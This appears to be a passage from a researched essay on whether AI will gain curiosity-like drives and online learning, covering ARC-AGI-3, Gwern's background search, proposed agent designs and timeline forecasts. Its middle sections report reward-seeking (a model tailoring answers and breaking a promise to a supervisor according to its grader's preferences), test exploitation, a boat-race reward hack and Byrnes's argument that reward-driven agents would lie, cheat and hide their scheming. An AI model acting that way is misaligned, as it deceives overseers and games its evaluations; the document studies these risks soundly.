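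ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with the harness that preserves its earlier reasoning, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even successful models would need more exploration than people. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public and count only those who completed each level. Astra also recorded the rules of the games in a compact notation of its own, which it used to plan its moves.

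The games do not reward curiosity itself. Astra gathers information because it needs it to win, so exploration can be a skill that a model uses to reach a goal. But someone placed Astra in a game that had a goal to discover. The games are also deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so an agent never has to decide whether something is noise. ARC Prize acknowledges that the benchmark does not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

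### Gwern's proposal for background search

In *LLM Daydreaming*, the writer Gwern proposes a way for language models to look for ideas that nobody has requested. Gwern asks why models that knew so much had not produced a breakthrough, which was a reasonable question before the proofs of 2026. Gwern suggests that this was because the models' weights are frozen and they think only when someone prompts them. People keep thinking in the background, and sometimes have ideas about things they had not been working on.

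In Gwern's scheme, software repeatedly picks two random items from a store of facts and prompts a model to find a non-obvious connection between them. It then prompts a critic to score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The best ideas go into the store, where later rounds can combine them with other items.

A store of 10,000 items contains about 50 million pairs, and almost none of them produce a good idea. But each good idea added to the store creates another 10,000 pairs, so the search does not run out of material. Gwern guesses that the search could cost up to 20 times as much as a model's ordinary work and thinks few customers would pay for it. AI companies might therefore run it themselves and train cheaper models on the results.

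The scheme relies entirely on recombination, which Gwern regards as a possible source of real insight. It requires only a database and ordinary prompts, and the critic's score serves as an intrinsic reward. If it worked, engineers could give first-phase systems a form of curiosity and, by training them further on the results, a slow form of learning.

The critic is the weak point because some bad ideas among millions of candidates will happen to score well, and each one that enters the store can lead to more bad ideas. Gwern asks whether outside reviewers should check ideas before the system saves them. Epoch AI's finding that models prefer their own output to better human work suggests that they should. In mathematics, a proof checker could do this, but most fields have nothing comparable.

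### Goals that come from users and from training

Users can already give an agent a goal that takes weeks, and it will set many smaller goals along the way, which is enough for most paid work. The case for drives is stronger in research, where nobody can specify the most important discoveries in advance. A reward for learning progress could keep a system working on a promising question long before there is a result to judge.

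A user might also delegate this choice by telling an agent to study whatever it finds most promising. *Is this machine playing?* studies a related case, in which a capable agent acts without any reward or curriculum to guide its choice of activities. To replace a drive, the user's instruction would have to keep the agent on a useful course for years, which is much harder than finding an activity for one afternoon.

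Training can also produce goals that nobody planned. In one experiment, an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin that, during training, was always at the right end of the level. It learned to run to the right, whether or not the coin was there.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for a more general goal of this kind in language models. They call a model reward-seeking if it changes its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the program or model that scores its answers. When a request for a random odd number came with a stray block of text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, one model in training answered 4.

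Models can be suspicious of claims in their context, so the researchers changed their beliefs through training. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of Python code and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The second copy's documents reversed the preferences. Then

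grader gap = rate of the style in the first copy − rate of the style in the second

If the first copy used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. Both copies learned about both styles, so the gap can't simply come from one style being mentioned more often.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed near zero. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete the task. Whether the later version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or completing the task. This belief affected the earlier version's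 behaviour much less.

As a check, Højmark and colleagues also measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

The study is good evidence that training on assigned tasks can create a broad tendency that no designer intended. This weakens Kanan's argument that language models have no goals because next-token prediction gives them none. But a reward-seeking model looks for whatever its grader will score highly, which is very different from choosing its own questions. The definition also covers a model that seeks high scores only to protect some other goal. The measurements do not show how strong the tendency is in released models, which go through safety training.

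### Why Byrnes expects ruthless agents

Byrnes expects a much more dangerous version of this problem in the second phase. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), he argues that an agent run by reward and planning would lie, cheat and let people die whenever doing so served its goals. He thinks such behavior will be the default unless researchers find a way to prevent it.

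Byrnes argues that an AI acting at random would practically never found a successful company or a new science, so an AI that did these things would need a way to find the right actions. He thinks only two methods work in practice. One is to imitate skilled people. The other is to want certain outcomes and search for actions that bring them about, as in reinforcement learning and planning.

A model that imitates people copies their restraint along with their skill, but Byrnes does not think it can go far beyond what they already know. An agent that searches for ways to earn reward can go further, but it will consider any action that works. If designers reward it for making a person happy, it could forcibly drug that person. If they punish it for lying, it may learn only to avoid getting caught. Byrnes expects the same problem if someone extends language models to superintelligence, because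 their further progress would have to come from search.

People also learn from rewards and make plans, yet most are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which he wants to use as a starting point for AI. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two of these drives. Sympathy Reward makes people feel good when they think a friend is happy and bad when they think a friend is suffering. Approval Reward is the same mechanism applied when the friend is thinking about them. Byrnes believes Approval Reward leads to pride, a lasting self-image and a wish to follow social norms. Both drives depend on what a person believes about someone else's feelings, so they can operate when nobody is watching. LeCun's proposed architecture also has a broadly similar built-in term, the intrinsic cost.

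Sympathy alone would not make a very powerful agent safe, because the agent might put everyone on a heroin drip. Byrnes hopes Approval Reward would make the agent respect what people want for themselves. He would leave out drives such as spite. Curiosity would not make the agent safe either, because rewarding learning progress gives it no reason to stop a harmful experiment that is teaching it a lot.

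Byrnes does not claim to have a working design. An AI might fail to sympathise with people, or care so much about teddy bears that it spent resources on their welfare. Human honesty may also depend partly on the fear of getting caught, a fear that a far more powerful agent would not have. Byrnes has wavered on how serious this last problem is.

### Replies to Byrnes

One reader of the essay thought developers could keep training a model's character as it learned. Its existing values would then influence what it took from new experience, as people's values do. Byrnes replied that a system inventing one field after another needs some standard for deciding which ideas to keep, or its errors will accumulate. He thinks this standard would act as an objective, and that after enough learning it would outweigh the good behaviour the model had picked up from human text. His argument is stronger for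 a system that learns for centuries than for one that spends a year learning a company's accounts.

Another reader argued that ruthlessness is a poor strategy when others can detect it. The reader said that people evolved real loyalty because pretending to care takes effort and usually fails in the end, and that AI developers can watch their systems much more closely than people watch each other. Byrnes answered that pretending is mentally easy, since people can discuss the plot of a television programme and then its actors without confusing the two. He also warned that training an AI against signs of scheming might teach it to hide its thoughts. The reward-seeking study somewhat supports his side, since a model that is honest because it thinks the grader rewards honesty would do well on an honesty test.

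In the same exchange, Byrnes says that a very good planner who wanted only to have many grandchildren could copy anything useful that love or curiosity leads other people to do. He says evolution gave people these drives anyway because it could not build such an abstract goal into the brain, and because people are not good enough at long-term planning to pursue one effectively.

If that is right, a sufficiently capable AI would not need curiosity as a separate drive, because it would explore whenever the information was worth the effort. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 fit this view. Curiosity would still be useful when an agent could not estimate the information's value, as often happens in basic research.

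A reader of the later essay proposed making AI systems risk-averse. If an agent's satisfaction can never exceed 1 and a modest guaranteed payment brings it to 0.9, an 80% chance of taking over the world is worth at most 0.8, so the agent prefers the payment. Byrnes objected that an agent willing to risk a later disaster for a payment now might also earn that payment with advice that sounds good but does not work.

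Liron, who shares much of Byrnes's pessimism, said that Claude Code had made him doubt part of the argument. It does difficult work, stays friendly and stops when it has finished, which he had expected to be harder. Byrnes thinks this shows little about the future systems he worries about, because he believes current models get their abilities mainly from imitation.

That reply makes his prediction hard to test on current models, but he has named some results that would count against it. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a model entirely by reinforcement learning from random weights and the model was not ruthless. He would probably be confused if a pretrained model went through so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language, yet it still behaved well. Silver's company could provide a test close to the first case if it succeeds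 in training capable systems without human data.

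## Second-phase agents: separate designs or extended language models

An agent with online learning and a curiosity reward would still need a way to decide when to explore, when to watch someone else and when to get on with its task. Engineers now make these decisions before a model's release, when they collect the data, set the order of training and design the rewards. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes a design in which part of the agent makes these decisions. The design is based mainly on how infants and animals learn.

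### Systems A, B and M

System A learns by observing. It receives one part of the data and predicts another, such as the next moment of a video. Training adjusts its weights to minimise

average of loss(f(x), y)

Here x is the part it receives, y is the part it has to predict, and f(x) is its prediction. In language model pretraining, for example, y is the next token. System A can learn from huge amounts of data, but it can't choose what data to get next, and it's hard for it to distinguish causes from coincidences by observation alone.

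System B learns by acting. It adjusts its choice of actions to maximise the average of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is slightly below 1, as in the deep Q-network. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps later counts as 0.73. System B can discover solutions that nobody has shown it, but it needs a great many attempts.

System M controls the other two systems but doesn't process video or move motors itself. Its inputs are a few summary signals, such as the size of System A's prediction error, the battery level, or whether a face is looking at the robot. In response, it connects and disconnects the other parts, turns their learning on or off, and sets internal rewards for System B. It also controls a memory of past episodes. Dupoux and colleagues propose that System M follow a fixed table of rules, so it has no objective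 of its own to optimise while the agent is running. The agent's innate drives come from this table.

Suppose a household robot of this kind has to open a jar with a childproof lid. It has seen only ordinary lids, so System A predicts that a twist will loosen this one. The lid clicks and turns but stays on, and the prediction error rises sharply. System M's table might select exploration when the error is high, the battery is full and there is no sign of danger. System M therefore turns on System A's learning and rewards System B for actions that reduce the prediction error. System B tries pulling, squeezing and pressing. When it presses and twists together, the lid comes off.

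After a few repetitions, System A can predict this result, so repeating it brings little internal reward. System M then switches System B back to the reward for opening jars, and System B learns to make the successful movement more often.

If the experiments had failed, System M could have directed the cameras at a person opening a similar jar. Because the robot's hand differs from a human hand, the robot would have to work out what the person's movement achieved and find its own movement with the same effect. Robotics companies often avoid this problem by having people operate the robot directly, which limits how quickly they can add skills. Later, while the robot charges, System M could disconnect the cameras and motors and train both systems on stored episodes, much as sleeping animals replay their experiences. A software agent could go through the same cycle with an unfamiliar program,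 observing the screen and issuing commands.

Many of the parts already exist. MuZero, a game-playing program, learned a model of each game and used it to plan, and researchers have tested curiosity rewards for decades. Dupoux and colleagues see even the training of a language model as System A followed by System B, with engineers acting as System M. Their main new idea is to automate the engineers' part, but they have not built or tested the combined system. They call it a "tentative blueprint", leave most of System M's rules unspecified, and think fully autonomous learners with a broad range of abilities are probably decades away.

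### An outer loop modelled on evolution

The three systems are hard to start because each depends on the others. System A needs the data that System B's actions produce, System B needs System A's predictions to act sensibly, and System M needs meaningful signals from both. With random weights, none of them would produce much that the others could use. Animals avoid this problem because evolution has partly organised their brains before birth. Human newborns, for example, prefer to look at faces, and a preference for a dark T shape on a light background is enough to produce this behaviour.

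Dupoux and colleagues therefore propose a second, slower loop of learning. Let φ be a list of numbers that serves as the agent's genome. The loop has four steps:

1. A program uses φ to set System M's rules and the starting weights of Systems A and B.
2. The agent lives in a simulated environment, where Systems A and B learn and System M stays fixed.
3. At the end of the agent's life, a fitness function gives it a score.
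4. An optimiser changes φ to improve the score, and a new life begins.

People would design only the environments and the fitness function. Irie and colleagues used a similar method to learn a learning rule for recognising images, but here the inner loop would be an agent's entire life.

The outer loop takes a lot of computation because each whole life gives it just one data point. Dupoux and colleagues expect it to need millions of lives, each with millions of data points. A million lives with a million data points each would come to a trillion data points. If a life lasted one simulated year, 1,000 simulators running 100 times faster than real time would take ten years to get through a million lives. More computers would shorten this, but the simulations also have to be realistic enough for the skills to work outside them, and realism slows them down. Dupoux and colleagues suggest starting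 with simple environments and gradually making them more varied.

The design also shares a weakness with evolution. The outer loop selects agents for fitness, but during its life each agent acts on internal rewards that are only proxies for fitness. Animals evolved to reproduce, yet the drives that usually help them do so can also lead to addiction and self-harm. An artificial agent could go wrong in the same way under conditions that were missing from the simulations.

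### Where three other designs get knowledge and goals

LeCun had already published his own design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes agents that learn mainly from the results of their actions. Byrnes expects brain-like AI based on the human cortex's learning algorithm. The table compares these designs with Systems A, B and M.

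| Design | Source of knowledge | Source of goals | What learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems A, B and M | Observation and action, with a start from the outer loop | System M's internal rewards and outside tasks | Systems A and B, while System M stays fixed |
| LeCun's 2022 design | Prediction of observations | A fixed intrinsic cost and the costs of each task | The world model and the critic |
| Learning from experience | Mostly the agent's own actions and their results | Measurements chosen to suit a user's goal | The agent and its reward function |
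| Brain-like AI | Learning from scratch, including from other people | Innate drives | A cortex-like algorithm that never stops learning |

In LeCun's design, a world model predicts the results of possible actions, and a cost module rates each prediction by the discomfort it would bring. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, this module has a hard-wired intrinsic cost, which measures immediate discomfort such as damage or the violation of a built-in rule, and a trainable critic, which predicts later discomfort. If a robot burns its hand on a stove, the damage raises the intrinsic cost, and the critic can learn to expect that cost when the hand nears a glowing burner. The agent searches for the actions with the lowest total cost.

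The world model in LeCun's work does not try to predict every pixel. An encoder, E, first reduces each observation to a shorter list of numbers, and a predictor, P, works with these lists:

error = distance between P(E(now), action) and E(next)

LeCun calls this a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In his conversation with Manyika, he compares it to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume while ignoring the positions of individual molecules. If the encoder produces the same list for every observation, the error is zero even though the system has learned nothing, so developers have to prevent this collapse during training.

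LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be unchangeable to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors", a passage Byrnes quotes in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A fixed cost stops an agent from changing its drives through learning, but it also makes design mistakes permanent. If the designers forget to include harm to bystanders, experience will not add it.

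Silver and Sutton put less weight on built-in drives. Their main complaint is that people usually judge a model's answer before anyone has tried it. If an expert rates a cake recipe by reading it, the model can't discover a good recipe that the expert underrates, but it could if people baked the cake and said how it tasted. They call a reward grounded when it depends on what happened, as the taste of the cake does. A user might ask for help getting fitter, and a neural network would turn heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a reward. If the user then reported feeling worse, the network would change how it combined the measurements. Such an agent would learn online, but its goals would come from its user, so it would have only one of the two features that define the second phase.

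Byrnes bases his view on the brain as a working example. He regards the cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units, as one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. People invented farming, computers and rockets with the same basic brain design. He expects developers to prepare a language model to run a restaurant by collecting emails from restaurant owners or building a simulated restaurant. A person can open a restaurant without doing either and learn along the way. Byrnes has no blueprint for this learning algorithm, and he hopes nobody will find it until there is a much better plan for making it safe.

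### What researchers and companies have built

The clearest success of learning from experience is in mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton note that it was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The checker supplied the reward, so no person had to judge each proof, but the system still needed human proofs to start with, and its goal was always to prove the statement it was given.

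The best-known robot result for LeCun's approach came from his time at Meta. Transformer reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2, a world model trained to predict in this abstract way, learned to move particular objects it had not seen before on command. This is good evidence that knowledge gained from watching can guide action. But the tasks were short, and a person chose them, so the robot did not have to decide what was worth learning.

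LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The same article reports that May preprints by researchers close to him supported JEPA's training target but found current models brittle. As of September, AMI's head of world models, Michael Rabbat, still described the company as in a "research and building phase", according to a TechCrunch report cited in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

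Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, intends to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $5 billion in April. Three of the new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which could beat the best human players of the video game StarCraft II. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply the processors for what it calls "superlearners", according to *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026). The funding and hiring do not show that the method will work outside games and mathematics.

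Sutton has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. They plan to have the system learn a separate step size for each weight in its network. Most weights would then barely change when the network trains on a new example, which should protect old knowledge. In the Sequoia Capital interview, they describe a research plan, not yet a working system.

Sutton also said there that nobody in the field has built a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. MuZero seems to be an obvious counterexample. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models whose abstractions the system has discovered itself. He said that elite athletes often have their own words for very specific movements, or no words at all, and that no existing AI system invents useful units of action like these and plans with them. The narrower claim is more plausible, and it gives Oak Lab a specific capability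 to demonstrate.

World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, already has a working world model of another kind. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that can generate up to a minute of video with precise camera control and reconstruct a real place from one or more images. Atlas is a transformer pretrained on text, images, video and 3D data, and like language models, it improves with more training computation. It predicts how a world looks and changes, but it has no drives and shows no sign of learning during use. A company can therefore sell a "world model" without leaving the first phase. In March, Alexandre LeBrun, AMI's chief executive, predicted that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding".

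### Reasons to expect a break

The strongest reason to treat the second phase as a separate technology is that its systems would not get most of their abilities from human text. Silver and Sutton point out that an AI trained only on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and that no amount of imitation would correct this mistake. People replaced such ideas by making predictions and checking them.

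Byrnes goes further and thinks imitating existing text would be of little use. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. A language model in pretraining becomes more likely to produce Bob's words in the same situation. Byrnes suspects that building this reflex into Alice would make her understand less. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical sign language without having learned one, and he doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical language would do the same. His brain-like AI could still read books, but it would read and question them as a person does.

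The objectives differ too, because System M or an intrinsic cost would keep producing rewards and penalties after an assigned task ended. This would make such an agent harder to direct, and Dupoux and colleagues accept that more freedom to explore makes good behaviour harder to guarantee.

There may also be a technical obstacle to converting existing models. Javed says that developers could not just update a present-day language model with Oak Lab's algorithms, because the network has to learn how to learn while it is acquiring its knowledge. They would have to train a new model from scratch. He expects performance to get worse before it gets better, and thinks that large AI companies are too committed to their products to accept this. If so, the second phase could start with new models from different companies. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers large language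 models a dead end.

### Reasons to expect gradual change

Reinforcement learning, saved notes and periodic retraining already give language models crude versions of innate drives and online learning. An outside observer would struggle to tell an agent that combined these methods over months of work from one that learns continually.

Silver and Sutton write that the move to learning from experience may already have begun with language models, and that current technology is a sufficient foundation if researchers choose the right algorithms. They treat adaptation within the context as a form of reinforcement learning, so an agent with fixed weights could count as learning from experience. Kanan and Byrnes would not accept that definition, and Sutton himself now objects strongly to fixed weights, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as learning.

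Javed describes an existing system that falls between the phases. Cursor updates its code-completion model with data from many users, which he accepts as continual learning. He considers it inefficient because a programmer who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data. But giving each programmer a separately updated copy would improve a language model and would hardly count as a new kind of AI.

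A new learner could also start with a pretrained model. LeCun says that pretraining is a good starting point for scientific models when data from a particular experiment are scarce, and Dupoux and colleagues note that some robots already use large pretrained models to guide their movements. This might remove much of the need for the outer loop. Developers could use a pretrained network as System A instead of evolving its starting weights over millions of lives, write the first version of System M by hand, and let System B learn from there. Javed requires a fresh start, but even he would be willing to train a new foundation model with Oak Lab's methods. That model would have new weights and a new learning rule but could use much of the same text as existing models.

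One critic of Byrnes argues that engineers will extend language models even if he is right about the cortex, because the first version of a better algorithm will be weak and combining it with language models will be useful sooner. Another adds that evolution built the brain through small changes that each had to be useful, so copies of its parts should be useful too. A third reader objects that although engineers developed the steam engine gradually, someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Byrnes likewise thinks that AI researchers already know about most of the brain's other learning methods and lack only the important one.

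The history of Go programs gives some support to both sides. The original AlphaGo first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing against itself. Within two years, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became much stronger without using any human games. But Go has exact rules and a perfect simulator. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the game-playing systems never extended to open-ended problems, which was one reason the field turned to human data.

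On this evidence, the first agents with lasting online learning will probably be built from pretrained models. AlphaProof and today's reasoning models both started with human data and then learned from results, while systems that did without human data have had their major successes mainly in games. Companies also have a strong reason to keep a starting point that cost them billions of dollars. A hybrid might still be unable to keep learning over years, and if Byrnes is right that imitation gets in the way, a system without it will eventually do better. In that case, a separate technology would arrive as forecast, but not immediately after the first phase.

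The starting point could matter for safety too. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that models trained on human writing start with roughly normal human values, which developers can then adjust. Agents trained only on rewards don't start with those values. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat race drove in circles to collect points and never finished. A hybrid would start with some human restraint, although Byrnes expects that restraint to fade over long learning from rewards.

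### How to recognise a new phase

To find out whether an agent has really learned from its work, a developer could save a copy on the day of release and let the original work for a year. The copy would then receive all the notes that the original had made, and both would attempt the same new problems. The part of the original's ability that depends on changes to its weights would be

(original's score − copy's score) / original's score

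If the original scored 80 and the copy 76, the figure would be 5%, and the agent would be a first-phase system with good notes. If the copy scored 20, the figure would be 75%, and most of the agent's ability on those problems would have come from online learning.

Learning speed is also informative. Dupoux and colleagues suggest comparing people and machines by the number of attempts they need to learn a new video game, or the hours of speech they need to reach a child's level in a language. The game or language would have to be unfamiliar, because a pretrained model could otherwise succeed by using what it learned in pretraining.

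A break in the technology would show up in how much computation training takes. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to reach human level with about one gaming graphics card, even when it learns from scratch. If a small laboratory matched the best language models with a thousandth of their computation and no pretraining on human text, it would be very hard to describe the result as an extension of present methods. If the first good continual learners instead came from the largest data centres and followed the usual relationship between computation and performance, they would be better described as a continuation of those methods.

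Drives need a different test. Javed asks who would produce the training data if all the engineers at the AI companies went on holiday. Developers could try this with a single system by leaving it alone for six months with an environment, a fixed amount of computation and no tasks. An agent with online learning but no drives should change little, because it would have no reason to do anything, while a second-phase agent should learn useful skills without being asked.

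## When the second phase might begin, and what would come first

No company has announced a system that passes tests like these, so every date for the second phase depends on unfinished research. Forecasters give dates from 2026 to about 2050, partly because they are predicting different events.

### What the forecasts put a date on

Patel, LeCun, Hassabis, Kanan, and Dupoux and colleagues have said when they expect something like the second phase. So have Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic; Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now heads Safe Superintelligence; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI could overtake people. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

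| Forecaster | What the date refers to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas | Continual learning solved in a satisfying way | 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | Even odds that AI learns on the job as people do | End of 2028 |
| LeCun | A new paradigm replaces language models | 2028 to 2030 |
| Hassabis | Even odds of AGI | 2030 |
| Sutskever | A system that learns as well as a person, then becomes superhuman | 2030 to 2045 |
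| Patel | Even odds that AI learns on the job as people do | 2032 |
| Kanan | The first genuinely human-like systems | Mid-2030s |
| Superforecasters (median) | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Experts (median) | The same | 2050 |
| Dupoux and colleagues | Fully autonomous learners with a broad range of abilities | Probably decades away |

Douglas, Kokotajlo, Sutskever and Patel each give a date for some form of learning from experience. Nobody in the table gives a separate date for innate drives, although the systems that Kanan and Dupoux describe would need them.

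LeCun and Hassabis have predicted when certain events will happen, but those events could happen without a second phase. In January 2025, LeCun predicted that the language-model paradigm would last three to five more years, but the world models that replace it might also have fixed weights. In July 2025, Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, but he is unsure whether AGI needs any big new idea.

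The panel's medians are conditional on its milestone being reached this century. The second phase could begin before or after the milestone, because a continual learner might exist for years before it could beat the best tax lawyers, or language models might reach the milestone with fixed weights. But if Byrnes is right that the new systems will become superhuman very soon after they first do anything impressive, anyone who expects the milestone around 2050 should also expect the second phase to begin late.

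Patel and Kokotajlo disagree more narrowly. In 2025 both thought AI would probably be able to do a business's taxes from start to finish by about the end of 2028, but Patel's date for online learning was 2032, four years after Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo expected AI to become a superhuman programmer around early 2028 and then speed up research so much that an advance that seemed four years away would arrive later that year. If Patel's date reflects research at its ordinary pace, Kokotajlo's requires research to go more than four times as fast.

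Another way to estimate the date is to guess how many ideas are missing. One sceptic of language models did this in 2025 and put the decisive advance in the 2030s, but nobody can know how many ideas are still needed. A participant in the same discussion based an estimate on spending instead. AI companies cannot keep increasing their spending on computation at the present rate much beyond 2030, after which the scale of training will grow only as fast as chips improve. To the extent that breakthroughs depend on scale, they are therefore more likely before about 2030 than in the years just after.

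### Forecasts that are already due

Transformer quotes Douglas as saying that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than four weeks left in the year, his prediction looks wrong, because no company has released a frontier model that changes its own weights in use.

The word "satisfying" is somewhat open to interpretation, because many customers might be content with better notes and occasional fine-tuning. But nobody has publicly shown a model that meets Patel's standard of getting better at a job over months, though an unreleased system could meet it and Douglas would then be right.

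Other optimistic statements are harder to check. In August 2025 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed, but he gave no date. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought that "three or four or five" big papers would be enough. He presumably meant papers as important as the one that introduced the transformer. Researchers have published far more than five papers on the subject since then, but it takes years to find out which ones are that important.

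The next forecast to be tested is in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which developers start in early 2027 by adding weekly and then daily fine-tuning runs, with more and more data from real work. Kokotajlo called this first version "janky" and expected better methods by the middle of the year, though his median for the wider AI take-off had already moved to 2028 when the scenario appeared. Cursor already does part of this for code completion. If no general-purpose model learns this way by the summer of 2027, the scenario will have been too early on this point.

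### Estimating the wait from past advances

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried to estimate the date without knowing what the missing idea is. He argues against the view that if AGI needs a new paradigm, it must be too far away to worry about.

Alexander first asks how different the new paradigm would have to be. LeCun expects it to use deep learning but not language models, so it would take an advance about as large as the transformer, introduced in 2017. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, wants to combine deep learning with something else. That would take an advance about as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

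He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for a years can be expected to last about a years more. The reasoning behind it is simple. Let T be the whole time between the last advance of a given size and the next one. If there is nothing special about today, the fraction of that time that has already passed, a/T, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The next advance comes within x years if T is at most a + x, which means that the fraction a/T is at least a/(a + x). The chance of this is

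chance within x years = x/(a + x)

For an advance the size of the transformer, *a* is 9, and the chance reaches 25% after three years and 50% after nine, in 2035. For an advance the size of deep learning, *a* is 16, and the chance reaches 25% after a little more than five years and 50% after 16, in 2042. By 2032, six years away, the chance is 6/15, or 40%, for an advance the size of the transformer and 6/22, or 27%, for one the size of deep learning.

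Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs a big new idea should give it a 25% chance of appearing within three to five years. With a = 9, the same formula also gives a 10% chance that the next advance takes more than 81 years.

The result depends on which past advance the missing one resembles. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes chain-of-thought reasoning, in 2024, and the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967. If the second phase needs only another advance like chain of thought, a is 2 and the chance by 2032 is 75%. If it needs one like the multi-layer perceptron, a is 59 and the chance is 9%. To choose between these numbers, a forecaster has to decide whether engineers could extend language models into continual learners, a question the formula doesn't address.

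Advances are also hard to date. The transformer paper combined several existing ideas, and researchers had already been using attention, the transformer's central mechanism, in machine translation for about three years. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, participants cut the training time by a factor of 15 through 21 separate improvements. If online learning also develops gradually, nobody will be able to name the year it arrived.

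Because the formula uses a single past event, its median moves two years later for every year that passes without a new paradigm. If none has arrived by 2032, a will be 15 and the median will be 2047. The assumption that there is nothing special about today is also doubtful. Alexander considers the objection that researchers find the easiest ideas first, and answers that fields usually gain researchers, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. AI has gained them at an unprecedented rate, so he expects the next paradigm to come sooner than the formula predicts. That is reasonable if the new researchers are looking for a new paradigm, but many of them work on improving language models.

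The second phase needs both online learning and useful drives. If each required a separate advance as important as the transformer, and each advance had an independent 40% chance of arriving by 2032, the chance of having both by then would be 16%. This estimate is probably too low, because researchers already know how to program an intrinsic reward, and one good learning algorithm might make both work.

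Finally, an idea has little effect until someone builds a large system with it. ChatGPT, for example, came five years after the transformer. Alexander replies that most of those years went into scaling up, and that companies now have the hardware. Ryan Greenblatt made a similar point in his reply to Patel, estimating that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. He expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations before long, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes. With that much computation, a company could train a learner as efficient as a person almost at once.

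But the first version of a new algorithm is unlikely to be that efficient, and Javed expects results to get worse before they get better. If turning the idea into a useful system takes two years, the idea has to arrive by 2030 for the system to exist in 2032, and the chance falls from 40% to 31%. If it takes five years, as it did with the transformer, the chance is 10%. Alexander's calculation is therefore a good reason not to dismiss the next ten years, but it can't support a particular date.

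### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A model with fixed weights could help invent online learning even though it can't learn online itself. It can write the code for an experiment, run it, read the results and suggest what to try next. If continual learning needs six more years of research at the ordinary pace, and AI doubles that pace from now on, it will arrive at the end of 2029 instead of 2032.

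METR has published the most detailed evidence that this is happening. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

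The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Possible reasons for the difference are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

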